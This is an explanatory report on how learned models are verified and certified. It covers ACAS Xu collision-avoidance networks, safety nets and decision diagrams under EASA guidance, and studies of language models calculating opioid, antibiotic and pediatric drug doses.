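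Bak and Tran proved that the system was safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies only to networks with rounded inputs. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a failure in the original networks.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 failures per batch. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. In those 150 million simulations, no aircraft in a failed encounter flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

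Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results can't show which of these failures came from compression or whether the original table was safer. The table might have given the same advice, especially in the first case, where the main problem was the system's limited range.

### Agreement where a turn is needed

Another measure of the networks is their agreement rate, the share of table entries for which a network gives the same advisory as the table. Boniol and colleagues calculated it for five of the 45 networks, one for each of the five tables they studied. The networks matched 92 to 99 per cent of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57 to 70 per cent of the entries that called for a turn.

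An overall agreement rate can hide this difference. Suppose a table has 1,000 states, of which 950 need no turn and 50 do. If a network agrees with the table in 98 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, it agrees in 931 + 30 = 961 states, or 96.1 per cent overall. A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would score 95 per cent, even though it would never prevent a collision.

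Even the separate rates don't show how serious the disagreements are. If the table gives a strong left turn, a network that gives a weak left turn and one that gives no turn both count as wrong. A disagreement at the edge of a region, where two actions have almost the same score, may make little difference.

The low agreement on turns may arise partly because the networks almost certainly copied an earlier version of the table. In a row of 200 states, for example, the old table might list a turn in ten neighbouring states, and the new table in ten that start three states further along. A perfect copy of the old table would then agree with the new one in 7 of the 10 states where the new table lists a turn (70 per cent) and in 187 of the other 190 (98 per cent). Those rates are close to the best of the measured ones.

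Network size probably matters too. The large network of 2016 matched its own table on 90 to 94 per cent of turn advisories, but it had about 50 times as many parameters as each small network.

The penalty for ending an alert too early could be another cause. If the published networks were trained on data without this penalty, and Boniol and colleagues didn't add it back, the networks would advise "clear of conflict" too often. But the penalty applies only after a turn advisory, so it can't explain the low rate for the network for aircraft with no previous turn advisory. Boniol and colleagues also don't say whether they tested each network only on states with the vertical separation time it was trained for.

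They conclude that neural networks are systematically weak where correct advice matters most. Their figures are a good reason to report turn states separately but don't establish how much of the gap comes from the networks.

### What each kind of check covers

ACAS Xu, unlike the airliner version, rounds every reading to the nearest grid point. A program can therefore cover every possible reading by checking every table entry, without a special solver.

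Checking a table can also show how many states fail. Jeannin and colleagues found that 2.3 per cent of the states in the airliner table failed their safety condition. Reluplex, however, stops at the first counterexample it finds, which might be the only one in the range or one of millions. The 3,957 counterexamples in the vertical system therefore show how many queries failed, but not how often the network gives bad advice.

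Checking the table entries against one another doesn't show whether the grid is fine enough. Every intruder within almost five degrees of a grid point gets the same advice, even if the best action changes within that range. A network can respond to the exact angle, and a verifier such as Reluplex can check its output across the whole range. But the table has no entries between grid points to compare with that output, so engineers need a separate safety condition to decide whether the network's smoother advice is better or just different.

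Neither check fully covers the final advice when sensor readings are uncertain, because the software then averages the costs of several states.

Rounding the inputs makes a network as easy to check as a table but removes the advantage of using exact readings. As a compromise, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding to a finer grid than the table's and letting the network fill in the extra points. Doubling the number of values for each of the five inputs would give 32 times as many states, about 27.5 million. At the speed they measured, checking the larger network on all of them would take about 28 seconds.

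## Exact compression, partial tables and the rules for certification

Engineers can fit a collision-avoidance table onto a small computer without accepting a neural network's errors. They can keep the network and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong, or compress the table itself without changing any of its advisories.

### Storing only the network's mistakes

A safety net is a small lookup table of the states in which a network gives the wrong advisory. A program runs the network on every entry of the full table and saves the correct advisory for each mismatch. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and runs the network only if the safety net has no entry for the current state.

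Suppose a table gives advice for an intruder at ten distances:

| Distance (feet) | Full table | Network | Stored in the safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Strong turn | Strong turn | |
| 2,000 | Strong turn | Strong turn | |
| 3,000 | Strong turn | Weak turn | Strong turn |
| 4,000 | Weak turn | Weak turn | |
| 5,000 | Weak turn | No turn | Weak turn |
| 6,000 | No turn | No turn | |
| 7,000 | No turn | No turn | |
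| 8,000 | No turn | No turn | |
| 9,000 | No turn | No turn | |
| 10,000 | No turn | No turn | |

The network reproduces eight of the ten entries, so the safety net has to store the other two. If the intruder is 4,800 feet away, the software rounds the distance to 5,000, finds an entry and orders a weak turn. At 7,200 feet, it rounds to 7,000, finds nothing and runs the network, which correctly advises no turn. The software has to round first because a direct lookup of 4,800 would find nothing, and the network might then advise no turn.

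With this design, a poor network takes up more memory but doesn't give worse advice, because the store corrects every mistake.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified open-source collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). HCAS, which orders turns, has 40 small networks, and VCAS, which orders climbs and descents, has nine. On average, the networks covered 99.65 per cent of the entries in HCAS and 97.77 per cent in VCAS. Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS. On a workstation, HCAS produced an answer in 20 millionths of a second and VCAS in 46, although a collision-avoidance system needs only about one answer per second.

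The memory savings are less convincing. The table below compares the safety nets with a plain list that stores each state's advisory in one byte. A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Whole safety net system | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

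Christensen and colleagues report large reductions in size compared with a full ACAS X table, which needs at least 4,096 MiB. But HCAS and VCAS have far fewer states than the real system, and for both, the plain list of advisories is smaller than the safety net. The comparison with this list is fair because the researchers trained the networks only to pick the best advisory, not to reproduce the cost of each action. They warn that their sizes aren't estimates for a certified system.

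A short formula shows when a safety net saves memory. If a table has N states, the network is wrong in a share e of them, and each correction takes b bytes, then

total size = size of the networks + N × e × b

The plain list takes N bytes, so the corrections alone take up less space only if e × b is below 1. In VCAS, each correction takes about 280 bytes because of the search structure that holds it, so e × b is 0.0223 × 280 = 6.2. Christensen and colleagues propose a 17-byte format, which lowers the product to 0.38, and estimate that the whole VCAS system would shrink to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the plain list, but larger than the 17.4 MiB the list would take if each entry were packed into four bits, which are enough to distinguish nine advisories. In HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the plain list, so a better format for the corrections can't make the whole system smaller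 than the list.

Safety nets might do better on a larger table. The five ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues tested have about 449 million states. If each correction took 21 bytes (five four-byte inputs and a one-byte advisory), the corrections would take up about 33 megabytes at the HCAS error rate and 210 megabytes at the VCAS rate. Listing a one-byte advisory for every state would take about 449 megabytes. No one knows whether networks would learn the real tables as accurately as they learned the simplified HCAS and VCAS tables.

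### Readings between the grid points

Christensen and colleagues' guarantee applies only at the grid points, and their software rounds every live reading to the nearest grid point before looking anything up. The HCAS grid has no distances between 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so the software treats an intruder at 43,900 feet as if it were at 40,000. Both aircraft in HCAS fly at 200 feet per second, so in a head-on approach they take almost ten seconds to close that 3,900-foot difference.

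Christensen and colleagues call this rounding a deliberate departure from the original tables, which they say use interpolation. But Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point, so the rounding may not be a departure for the turn table.

An earlier industrial study by Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proved agreement over continuous regions instead. They divided the space between grid points into boxes. For each box, a verifier determined which advisories the network could give anywhere inside and checked that the table also gave them at the box's corners. If the verifier couldn't prove this, the box went into the safety net. A fast, approximate program handled the easy boxes, and Reluplex and a similar solver handled the rest.

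In the ten-entry example, the table lists a strong turn at both ends of the box between 1,000 and 2,000 feet, so the network must advise a strong turn throughout. Between 5,000 and 6,000 feet, the table changes from a weak turn to no turn, so the network passes if it gives either of those advisories at every distance in the box. The proof covers readings that the table doesn't list, but it doesn't determine exactly where the advisory changes.

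The continuous proof covered much less than the full system. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft speeds and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. Covering all five of the networks' inputs would have required about 37 billion boxes.

Christensen and colleagues report that the best networks in the 2021 study matched 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of the table and needed safety nets of only 162 and 39 kilobytes. They give the sizes of the networks as 122 and 218 megabytes. These sizes are hard to explain, because Boniol and colleagues estimate that a published ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 units takes about 53 kilobytes, less than a two-thousandth of 122 megabytes.

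### Compressing the table with yes-or-no questions

Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of using a network. The diagram is a set of linked yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a result.

Suppose an aircraft should turn if an intruder is close and is also either ahead or approaching fast. If x means "ahead", y means "close" and z means "fast", the rule is

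turn = (x and y) or (y and z)

A table for this rule has eight entries, one for each combination of answers. A diagram needs three questions:

1. Is the intruder close? If not, don't turn.
2. If it is close, is it ahead? If so, turn.
3. If it isn't ahead, is it approaching fast? If so, turn. Otherwise, don't.

The diagram gives the same answer as the table in all eight cases. It is smaller because the four cases in which the intruder isn't close share a single result. Its size also depends on the order of the questions. If the first question were whether the intruder is ahead and the second whether it is close, the diagram would need four questions instead of three. The second question would have to appear in two places, because a "yes" would lead to a different next step in each.

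For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in Gray code, a form of binary in which neighbouring values differ by only one digit. Thirty binary digits identify any state, and each question is about one of them. Going from 3 to 4 changes all three digits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Gray code helps the program merge parts of the diagram.

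A program also searched for a good order for the questions. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. The final order puts most of the questions about the time until loss of vertical separation last, which suggests that this time affects the advice less than the other inputs. The published neural networks divide the table partly by this time, and Boniol and colleagues think another division might have worked better.

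The five finished diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, or 11.9 in total, compared with 944 megabytes for each original table. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out the costs of the actions. Boniol and colleagues estimate that the advisories alone would take about 94 megabytes per table, so on a fairer comparison the diagrams are roughly 34 to 52 times smaller. That is still much better than the safety nets achieved on the simplified tables.

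The diagrams become about 1.5 million lines of computer code, too many to review usefully line by line, so Boniol and colleagues ran the code on every table entry and found that it always gave the same advisory as the table. On four small computers, the code took an average of 3 to 7 millionths of a second, while the neural networks took 72 to 514. The slowest single answer took about six thousandths of a second, well within the one second available.

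### What the missing costs prevent

A diagram that stores only the best advisory can't handle several intruders, as Boniol and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are two intruders and the system adds the costs of each action:

| Action | Cost for intruder A | Cost for intruder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Turn right | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| No turn | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The diagram would give "turn left" for intruder A and "no turn" for intruder B. The best action for both is to turn right, but the software can't compute that from the two answers. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the minimum costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

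The missing costs can matter even with one intruder, because ACAS Xu averages costs when its sensors are uncertain. The German Aerospace Center's safety nets have the same weakness, because their networks also learned only the best advisory. Both methods reproduce the table's advice exactly, but not everything the flight software does with the table.

### What EASA asks of a learned model

Aviation's standard for ordinary software, DO-178C, expects engineers to write down what a program must do, trace each requirement to the code and test it. This works poorly for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from code written to meet a requirement. Still, according to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that the existing process can work for a few applications of learned models, such as reading runway signs, up to level C, the middle of five levels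 of criticality.

Engineers usually draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V, going down from requirements to detailed design and back up through testing. In a concept paper on machine learning, EASA adds steps for preparing the data, training the model and checking what it has learned, which turn the V into a W.

Two of EASA's objectives are especially hard for a learned model to meet. Objective LM-04 is for the developer to provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the model can perform on new inputs than on the data used to build it. Objective LM-10 is to test the trained model against its requirements.

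A textbook bound shows why LM-04 is difficult. Suppose a network has k possible settings of its parameters and engineers train it on n randomly chosen examples. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on all inputs exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

√[(ln k + ln 20) / 2n]

A network with 11,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 352,000 possible settings, so ln k is about 244,000. With a million examples, the bound is 0.35, so this calculation cannot rule out an error rate of about 35 per cent, even for a network that made no errors in training. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 1.2 billion examples. More advanced bounds can be tighter, but EASA notes that they are often too loose for large networks.

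A complete table removes the problem because, if the software rounds every reading to a grid point and engineers have checked every grid point, there are no new inputs within the operational domain. Engineers can count the errors instead of estimating the error rate. LM-10 also becomes simple, because the system must give the same advisory as the table, and each entry is a test of that requirement. Training and testing on the same data, normally a serious mistake, does no harm here.

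Christensen and colleagues say the same check covers EASA's objectives on stability and robustness, but this is true only inside the grid. A real aircraft can fly at up to about 1,013 feet per second (600 knots), but HCAS assumes 200. Software that moved every reading to the nearest grid point would treat the fast aircraft as a slow one, so it needs a separate check that rejects readings outside the table's range.

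EASA also wants developers to verify the model as installed, not just as trained. Rounding can vary between machines, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the full comparison with the software and hardware it plans to put in the aircraft.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

No finished set of rules covered learned models in aviation in September 2026. The main documents were at different stages:

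- **The current concept paper.** EASA published Issue 2 in March 2024, according to EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them and may take actions under their oversight (Level 2).
- **The proposed replacement.** On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3. EASA (2026) says that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate with no human user present. Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still described it as a proposed issue in September.
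- **The formal rules.** EASA opened a consultation on 10 November 2025 on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, under the rulemaking task RMT.0742. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal but not the second.
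- **The American plan.** The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. Christensen and colleagues still cite that version in 2026 as the agency's initial guidance.
- **The industry standard.** SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying learned models. Its SAE number appears as both AS6983 and ARP6983, and its EUROCAE number is ED-324. Christensen and colleagues describe it as forthcoming.

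The industry standard could matter as much as the regulators' own documents. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* explains that in aviation, expert committees draft standards, and once a regulator accepts one as a means of compliance, a company can obtain certification by showing that it followed the standard. Until then, a company has to persuade the regulator case by case.

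Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, used an early draft of the joint standard to build an assurance case for ACAS Xu. An assurance case is an argument that breaks a claim such as "the system is safe" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. They warned that parts of their argument might have to change to fit the final standard. An undated programme from ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, lists a talk on an exact implementation of ACAS Xu using the joint standard.

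The proposals in EASA's first AI consultation are also meant to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

Proposed Issue 3 would slightly weaken the case for safety nets. It splits LM-04 into two objectives. Developers address the first with a theoretical bound in advance and verify the second afterwards. Christensen and colleagues call the split an advantage because a full comparison with the table satisfies the second objective, but they also say that theoretical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first for large networks. A developer would have to persuade EASA that checking every possible input makes the advance bound unnecessary.

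### Is the network only a compressed table?

The 2026 safety nets are simply compressed tables, because their networks were checked against every table entry and corrected wherever they differed. After rounding, the system can receive only inputs that the table lists, and it returns only the answers that the table gives, so even poor training would not have changed any advisory.

This is good for safety, but safety nets meet the demand for generalization by ensuring that the network never has to generalize, so they offer little guidance on how to certify a network that faces new situations. They also give up the network's ability to use exact readings. The remaining benefit is a saving in memory, and the network should be judged on that basis against decision diagrams and ordinary packed lists.

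The 2021 study is a partial exception. Its proof covers readings between the grid points, where the network determines exactly when the advice changes. Even there, the network can give only the advisories that the table lists at the corners of the surrounding box.

Exact copying also does not validate the table itself. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal ground truth, but a safety net or decision diagram would reproduce the rule violations that Boniol and colleagues found in the ACAS Xu tables. At most, either method can show that the new system is as safe as the table at every grid point, provided that the rest of the flight software uses it as it used the table.

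A learned model can also help create a table. EASA says an AI tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. A model that proposed takeoff speeds for a table might therefore not need approval if a conventional program checked each speed before publication. The same model would need approval to calculate speeds in the cockpit, unless another system independently checked every result.

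### Tasks that have no table

A network that finds runways in camera images cannot be checked against a table, because no one can list every image the camera might record on approach. EASA expects the developer of such a system to define where it will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test normal and unusual cases, and monitor performance in service. It also warns that adding a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

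*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying such systems statistically. A public authority decides how often the system may fail and over what range of inputs. The developer must then show that the failure rate is below that limit. This separates the judgement about acceptable risk from the measurement, and keeps the developer from setting its own limit.

The measurement uses a method called RoMA, which doesn't need access to the network's parameters:

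1. Start with an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian.
2. Make many random small changes to it, for example by adding glare or noise.
3. For each altered picture, record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and try to transform them if they don't.
5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure.

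A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs and averages the results.

Suppose the highest wrong score averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails if it exceeds 0.50, which is six standard deviations above the average. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance of failure is about one in a billion. But the developer may have tested only 10,000 altered pictures. If one picture in a million has an unusual feature that raises the wrong score to 0.60, there is a 99 per cent chance that the sample contains none. The real failure rate would then be about a thousand times higher than the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a small but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified.

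Their suggested limit of 10⁻⁹, taken from aviation, makes this harder. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about

n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

randomly chosen inputs to estimate a rate to within 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence. At a million inputs per second, that would take about 73,000 years. Simply testing the system on 4.6 billion random inputs and finding no failures would support the same limit, without assuming a normal distribution, but it would still require billions of representative pictures.

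Aviation limits the chance of failure per flight hour, while RoMA estimates the chance per altered input, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each picture were a separate chance to fail, the limit per picture would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

Levy and Perl suggest dividing the permitted risk among different conditions, weighted by how often they occur. If glare occurs 10 per cent of the time with a failure chance of 4 × 10⁻⁹, a scratched lens 1 per cent of the time with 2 × 10⁻⁸, and sensor noise all the time with 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is

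0.1 × (4 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.01 × (2 × 10⁻⁸) + 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is just within the limit. The sum is a useful way to see where the risk comes from, but it includes only the conditions that someone thought to list.

The evidence for RoMA comes from much less demanding tests. On the small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. If 1 per cent here means one percentage point, as it does in another comparison that Levy and Perl cite, an error of that size is too large to distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a thousand.

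If the scores don't follow a normal distribution even after transformation, which often happens with text that contains typing errors, the formal guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit. That is reasonable only if the system can detect inputs outside the narrower range and refuse to act on them. Otherwise, the system would still act on inputs that the certificate doesn't cover.

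The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar conditions, and it lapses when the developer makes a significant change to the model. Christensen and colleagues interpret EASA's guidance to mean that statistical testing alone isn't sufficient, so such a certificate would probably be only part of the evidence for an aircraft system. Levy and Perl describe how the process would work for a car's automatic emergency brakes but report no measured failure rate. They also say that no major jurisdiction has yet set the acceptable failure rates required to begin the process.

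## Language models asked for a dose

Large language models, the learned models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text piece by piece using patterns from their training data. A doctor can type in a patient's details and ask for a dose. Unlike an ACAS Xu network, a language model accepts any question in any wording, so nobody can list all its possible inputs. Researchers instead ask it sample questions and count the wrong answers.

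What those counts mean depends on how much of the work the model did. It can:

- recall the medical facts and do the arithmetic itself
- read the facts from a table supplied with the question, then do the arithmetic
- pick out the patient's details and pass them to a calculator that people have tested
- write a new program for the calculation, which a computer then runs.

### One opioid conversion in four arrangements

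Doctors sometimes switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another, which they call opioid rotation. They look up the new dose in an equianalgesic table, which lists doses of different opioids that relieve pain about equally. They then usually reduce that dose, because a patient who is used to one opioid may be less used to another. *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to treating acute pain, puts the common reduction at about 25 to 50 per cent.

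Suppose a patient has taken 15 milligrams of morphine by mouth every four hours for a day, plus one extra dose of 10. An illustrative table lists 25 milligrams of oral morphine as equivalent to 5 of oral hydromorphone. The doctor chooses a reduction of 40 per cent:

1. The day's morphine is 6 × 15 + 10 = 100 milligrams.
2. The equivalent is 100 × 5/25 = 20 milligrams of hydromorphone.
3. After the reduction, it is 20 × 0.6 = 12 milligrams a day, or 2 every four hours.

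The language model's share of this work differs between the arrangements:

| Step | Model alone | Supplied table | Tested calculator | New program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the day's morphine | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Find the ratio | Model recalls it | Model reads it | Calculator | Model writes it into the program |
| Do the arithmetic | Model | Model | Calculator | Computer, following the model's program |
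| Apply the reduction | Model, if it remembers | Model, if the table mentions it | Calculator | Program, if the model included it |
| Report the dose | Model | Model | Model | Model |

A model working alone might recall a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 and calculate 25 milligrams before the reduction. It might also multiply by 5 instead of dividing and get 500 milligrams.

A supplied table removes the need to recall the ratio, but the model can still use the wrong entry. If the table also lists 2 milligrams for injected hydromorphone, the equivalent dose for a patient who needs injections is 8 milligrams a day. If the model uses the oral entry instead, it gets 20 milligrams, two and a half times the correct figure.

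With a tested calculator, the main risk is in the inputs. If the model reads "every four hours" as "four times a day", it enters 70 milligrams of morphine instead of 100, and the calculator, working correctly, returns 8.4 milligrams instead of 12. The pilots at Melbourne had the same problem when their tablet calculated correct speeds for the wrong weight.

A new program can contain a wrong ratio or formula, but people can read it, test it and then keep it as a calculator. The danger is running it on a patient's data before anyone has checked it.

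### Thirteen models with and without a table

Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on opioid conversions in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, a preprint that has not passed peer review. They described each fictional patient in four wordings. They also asked the models to convert between pairs of opioids at random doses, from 5 to 120 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day.

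An answer counted as accurate in the tight sense if it was between 0.85 and 1.15 times the expected dose, and in the broad sense if it was between 0.6 and 1.7 times. For an expected dose of 20 milligrams, the tight band runs from 17 to 23 milligrams and the broad band from 12 to 34. The broad band is generous for an opioid, since it includes doses up to 70 per cent too high.

Without a table, the models generally had low accuracy in the tight band. The wrong ratios varied widely between models and between pairs of drugs, but each model tended to use a similar one every time it converted a given pair. Asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer would therefore not help much. But a few test questions would reveal a consistent error, such as using a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, which makes every hydromorphone dose 25 per cent too high.

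The wording of the question accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in responses to the same scenario. At that percentage, if the average answers to four wordings were 14, 18, 22 and 26 milligrams, repeated answers to any one wording would typically differ from their average by only about 2.5 milligrams. A hospital that tested only one wording could therefore conclude that the model was reliable, even though a doctor who phrased the question differently could get a different dose. A calculator with fixed boxes for the drug and dose doesn't have this weakness.

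The researchers then added reference tables and explanations of the units to the prompt. This significantly improved performance, and over half of the models placed a high proportion of their morphine-equivalent conversions in the tight band, though as many as six did not. Marton and colleagues disclose that Marton works for Google, which makes language models, and state that she used no company resources and that her job did not influence the ranking.

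### Disagreement between the conversion tables

Scoring a model's accuracy requires a correct expected dose, but experts have revised their opioid conversion ratios. Older tables relied on short studies, often of single doses after surgery, and some date back to 1960. In *AAHPM Publications to adopt updated, evidence-based Opioid Equianalgesic Table*, Newport announces that the American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine will use a revised table, starting with its 2026 publications. The table comes from a 2022 book by the pharmacist Mary Lynn McPherson and uses newer research on patients who switched opioids.

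Newport expects some doctors to protest that they can't unlearn the old table, which many memorized early in their training. A language model may have a similar problem, because its training text probably includes decades of old tables and only a few years of the new one. Replacing a supplied table or updating a calculator takes effect at once, while retraining a model is slower and developers would have to test whether it had switched to the new ratios.

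Hospitals don't all use the same table either. *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals* reports interviews with hospital staff who took their ratios from textbooks, phone apps or memory. None knew of an approved conversion table at their hospital. One pharmacist had asked three doctors to convert the same opioid patch to oral morphine and got three different answers.

The differences can be large. *Opioid equipotency conversions for hospitalized infants*, a systematic review, lists two papers on newborns that treat 0.05 milligrams of injected fentanyl as equivalent to 1 milligram of injected morphine. Another source in the review gives 0.01 to 0.02 milligrams of fentanyl for the same amount of morphine. The highest of these figures is five times the lowest.

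Even with an agreed ratio, doctors have to decide how far to reduce the dose. The hospital calculator in *Optimizing deprescribing of hospital-initiated opioids* can start a rotation at 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the equivalent dose, which is 6, 10 or 20 milligrams of hydromorphone a day for the patient in the example. Testing can show that the calculator multiplies correctly, but not which percentage the doctor should choose.

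This makes some test results hard to interpret. A model that followed a table with a ratio of 4 to 1 would answer 25 milligrams in the example, which is outside the tight band of a test based on 5 to 1. A model that sensibly applied the 40 per cent reduction would answer 12 milligrams, which is also outside the band if the test uses the full equivalent as the correct answer. Differences between tables may explain some of the low scores that Marton and colleagues found, but they don't explain why rewording a question changed the answer.

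### Antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on a harder problem with no simple table. When a patient's kidneys fail, antibiotics can build up in the body, but a dialysis machine may remove them quickly, so the right dose depends on both effects.

Between July and September 2025, six researchers asked six chatbots about three fictional patients, one adult and two children. They compared the answers with doses they had agreed on from published research, and with Lexicomp, a drug reference many hospitals use. Each researcher also asked one chatbot the same questions in three separate sessions. The last column shows how much the daily dose varied between those sessions, as a percentage of the lowest dose, so a range of 200 to 2,000 milligrams counts as 900 per cent.

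| Chatbot | Agreement with the researchers' doses | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Google Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

Claude's score falls from 69 per cent to 28 per cent when the reference changes, although its answers are the same. Its variation would also be harder to compare with the other models', because the percentage leaves out the cases where Claude declined to recommend a dose.

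OpenEvidence, trained on medical literature, came closest to the researchers' doses. It cited real, relevant sources in all 18 responses and never used an equation for how the body handles the drug. ChatGPT used such equations in 15 of 18 responses, and the researchers judged all of them appropriate, but it matched the recommended dose only half the time.

In one case, Claude correctly calculated how fast the dialysis machine would clear the drug from a 10-kilogram child, but then recommended 320 to 400 milligrams a day without explaining how it got that dose. The researchers had agreed on a range of 800 to 1,200. Claude also gave its dose as 13 to 17 milligrams per kilogram per hour, instead of 1.3 to 1.7. Hambrick and colleagues worry that a busy doctor would find the equations convincing and trust the dose.

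Three patients are too few to rank the chatbots reliably, and the researchers mostly used free versions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The variation between sessions is still a serious problem, because a doctor who asks once cannot know whether another session would have given a dose several times as large.

### Questions that supply every number

Language models do much better when the question contains everything they need. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine questions about children's doses to 101 nurses and three models between June and August 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude answered all nine correctly, while the nurses averaged 93 per cent. The paper gives the Claude version as 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others.

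In one question, a child who weighs 10 kilograms needs 10 milligrams of medicine per kilogram, from a bottle with 1.25 grams in every 5 millilitres. The child needs 100 milligrams and the medicine contains 250 milligrams per millilitre, so the answer is 0.4 millilitres. The model doesn't have to recall a ratio, choose between tables or find the weight in a long patient record.

This is good evidence that some language models can handle routine dose arithmetic, though the third model, the much smaller Llama 3 8B, failed on three of the nine questions. It is also good evidence that experienced nurses make mistakes with this arithmetic. On the two hardest questions, 15 and 17 per cent of the nurses were wrong. But nine questions can't establish that a model is safe. A model that failed on one in ten questions of this kind would still have a 39 per cent chance of getting all nine right.

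The nurses took 27 minutes on average, compared with 15 to 75 seconds for the models. The standard deviation of the nurses' times was more than two hours, which suggests that some left the online survey open and did something else.

Suppan and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on doses of local anaesthetics, which can be toxic if the patient gets too much. They were more cautious, advising doctors to rely on their own expertise and a careful assessment of each patient until developers have built and validated more reliable tools. The two studies are compatible, because multiplying a weight by a dose printed in the question is easier than knowing which dose suits a particular drug and patient.

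### Grading each step

A model can get a nearly correct answer from incorrect working. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used set of medical calculations based on patient notes, counts many numerical answers as correct if they are within 5 per cent of the reference answer. A model that used yesterday's blood test instead of today's could pass if the two results were close, but the same mistake could give a dangerously wrong answer for a patient whose condition had changed overnight.

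In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty questions from the set and graded the other 940 step by step. A model passed a question only if it chose the right formula, extracted every value correctly, made no arithmetic errors and reached the right final answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent.

The new method is also much stricter about rounding, so hidden mistakes in reasoning don't explain all of that fall. An answer with two decimal places can be off by only 0.005. Answering 20.65 instead of 20.66 would fail, although the difference would have no noticeable effect on a patient. The grader was a language model. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with experts more often than non-experts did.

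Wang and colleagues then gave the models a way to look up formulas and had them write short programs to do the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on questions that use an equation:

| Model | Reasoning on its own | With formula lookup and a program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.9% | 64.4% |

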